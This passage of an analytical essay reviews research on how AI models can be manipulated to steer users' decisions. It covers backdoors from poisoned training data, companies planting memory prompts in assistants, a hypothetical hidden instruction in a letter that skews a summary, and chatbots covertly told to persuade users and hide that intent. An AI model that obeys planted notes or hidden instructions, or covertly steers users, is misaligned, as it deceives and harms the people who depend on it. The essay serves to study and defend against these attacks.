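Checking the facts did not protect her, because the assistant told her nothing false. AI manipulation may typically work this way. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent, which in some groups had a hidden aim. Invented information made up only 3.9 per cent of the agents' tactics in the financial tasks and 1.9 per cent in the emotional ones. Their most common tactic was to make an option sound pleasant.

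The four changes differ in how many people they affect and for how long. Poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model until its developers retrain or replace it. A planted note affects one user until she deletes it, and a hidden instruction on a web page may affect only a single answer. An operator can change the target for all its users at once and change it back before anyone has collected evidence.

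### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

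The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. In this case, a certain phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally, so standard tests could miss the backdoor.

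The study shows how few documents an attacker may need, but not that an attacker could use them to steer a decision. A user who gets gibberish knows at once that something is wrong. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar one. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

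The bakery owner's case is closer to an experiment by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, the smallest dose, roughly as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study, raised the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the favoured brand from 52.5 to 63.7 per cent. After the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, the increase was much smaller, from 51.3 to 53.6 per cent. With the largest dose, less than 15 per cent of the original effect survived in the two biggest models. This is somewhat reassuring about preferences planted in this way, although commercial models are far larger.

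### Notes and hidden instructions

Companies have already tried to plant notes in AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reported that in 60 days its security researchers found 50 different prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in fields including health and finance. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. The prompts told assistants, for example, to remember a company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

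The report counts attempts but doesn't show how many led to bad decisions. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported in its own assistant no longer occurred. The report's main example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after clicking such a button, is hypothetical. Still, the prompts are direct evidence that ordinary companies think the method is worth trying.

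A planted note is like a false address in the notebook that Otto uses in place of his memory. Clark and Chalmers left open whether an entry counts as Otto's belief only if he once endorsed it. Planted notes are a good reason to require endorsement, since otherwise a company could give Otto a new belief by writing in his notebook while he slept.

Hidden instructions in documents exploit a different weakness, which is that software may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to summarise each file. A landlord who has fallen out with a tenant sends the office a letter about her, with hidden text telling the model to describe her savings as undeclared income. The caseworker reads the summary, sees that it fits the file's high score, and stops the payment, and the reason she can give for her decision came from the landlord.

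### A bookshop with promoted titles

An operator can manipulate a system without breaking into it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was easy to notice because the topic was out of place. Manipulation that promotes a product is easier to hide, because someone who asks what to buy expects a recommendation.

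In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. They also asked participants which books the system seemed to have favoured. The detection score is the average share of these guesses that were right, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

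| Method of promotion | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

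The labels made little difference, and the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but even the covert chatbot led nearly twice as many people to a promoted book as the search page did. Most participants did not care much about their choice, however. When offered a dollar instead of the book, more than 60 per cent took the dollar. People may be harder to steer when they are choosing a payroll service or deciding whether to stop someone's benefits.

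### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues found a much weaker effect on political opinions. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and at the end of another eight weeks, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

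The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect may be zero, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift.

One reason for the weak effect is that the modified chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of its users. But this cannot be the only reason, because participants whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Longer or more frequent arguments might have worked better but would have been easier to notice. Even with short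 and infrequent mentions, users rated the modified chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The comparison between 1 and 21 points probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such effects can fade. In its experiments, AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, and raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

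Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion depended on how many factual claims a conversation contained, whether or not they were accurate. How strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. So someone in a long conversation with a dishonest chatbot cannot rely on noticing the falsehoods.

The results of the shopping and opinion experiments are compatible, because Salvi's participants had asked the chatbot for help with the choice it was trying to influence, whereas Velez's chatbot had to find a way to bring up basic income. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinions about five times as far, in standardised units, as the eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income, and more than half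 of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert influence may therefore be a greater danger in an office, where staff consult the software about every case, than in casual conversations that seldom touch on politics. Neither group tested covert influence on people making decisions at work.

### Small effects on many people

An average shift of one percentage point can matter if it reaches many people and pushes them all the same way, because a deliberate bias does not cancel out as independent errors partly do. In a referendum with 10 million voters, 3 million might use the same chatbot. If 1% of those users switched sides, their 30,000 votes would change the margin by 60,000, which could decide a close vote.

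However, this calculation assumes that the experimental result applies to the referendum. With a range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, the effect across the same 3 million users could be anywhere from 48,000 votes lost to 111,000 gained. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Voters in a real referendum would also hear from the other side. To judge the danger, researchers would need to know how often persuasive messages reach people in ordinary use and whether their effects last until polling day. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in one week of September 2026, about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation.

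Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is a good argument against effects of 21 points but a weak one against an effect of one point, which was hard to detect even in a controlled experiment with thousands of people.

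An average can also hide large effects on a few people. The bribed employee in the benefits office changed the outcome in only one file in a thousand, but he determined the result in those files.

### Whether she would endorse the decision

The bakery owner might feel differently about her contract if she learned that the payroll firm had planted a note in her assistant's memory. One test of whether the decision was her own is whether she would still endorse it after learning how it came about.

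The endorsement test has an advantage over definitions that require manipulation to be secret, because it also covers influence that a person knows about, such as the labelled promotions in the bookshop. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from her. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects that, under such a definition, manipulation ends as soon as someone exposes it, which encourages people to leave the problem to the victims instead of regulating the manipulators.

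Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, instead distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. The bakery owner's case has features of both, because she could inspect the reasons the assistant gave her but not the ones it left out.

Salvi and colleagues came close to running the endorsement test. After participants had chosen between their book and the dollar, the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. The share choosing the book, originally between 30 and 39 per cent, fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of those who had chosen the book after talking to a persuasive chatbot therefore gave it up. The proportion was probably higher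 among those with a promoted book, since the others had less reason to reconsider. Most people stood by their choice, but that is only weak evidence of endorsement, because a reader can resent the way a shop sold her a novel and still want to read it.

The test can also give the wrong answer. Someone may endorse a result only because the influence changed what they value, as biased writing suggestions may have done. Asking instead what they would have said beforehand would also count honest learning as manipulation. The pharmacist would not have endorsed ranking messages by urgency until she saw from her coding agent's first attempt that it mattered. People may also reject a good decision because they are angry that someone steered them.

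Swarup goes further, arguing that an agent that cannot detect attacks on its agency effectively has none, because it would keep making new plans while the adversary defeated each one. This seems too strong for the bakery owner, who deliberately hired a payroll firm and whose staff get paid. On the standard account, hiring the firm is her action even if she would disown it later. She did not intentionally reward a company for tampering with her assistant, just as the woman who left her gym did not intentionally lie. Because her decision fails the endorsement test, she has a good reason to end the contract and a complaint against the firm, but the decision is still hers.

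### Records, separation and comparison

A provenance record shows where a piece of text came from and when. The bakery owner could use one to see that her assistant saved the note on the day she clicked a button on the payroll firm's website. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistants' saved memories and delete any that seem suspicious, which would be easier if each memory showed its source. For training data, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They have not tested this, and it would also give less weight to honest comments on those pages. A provenance record does not show whether the text is true, and it offers little protection against an operator that keeps the records itself.

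Developers can also try to separate instructions from data, so that an assistant obeys its user and treats letters and web pages only as material to read. Microsoft lists this among the safeguards in its own products. It is difficult to do reliably because a language model receives instructions and data alike as text. Even perfect separation would stop only hidden commands. If the landlord's letter simply stated, falsely, that the tenant had a second job, the software would be right to include it in the summary. Separation would not necessarily stop the prompts behind the summary buttons, which reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, or manipulation by the operator, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow.

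Comparing several systems can reveal an omission even if nobody knows how it arose. If the bakery owner asks another company's assistant, or her own with its memory switched off, the missing rival may appear. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could repeat questions and look for changes. But auditors using new accounts would not find a note in one customer's memory, and would find a backdoor only if they happened to use its trigger. Systems from different companies may also have learned from the same poisoned pages, so their agreement does not prove that nobody has tampered with them. If they disagree, the owner still has to find out which one is right, perhaps by asking the rival firm for a quote.
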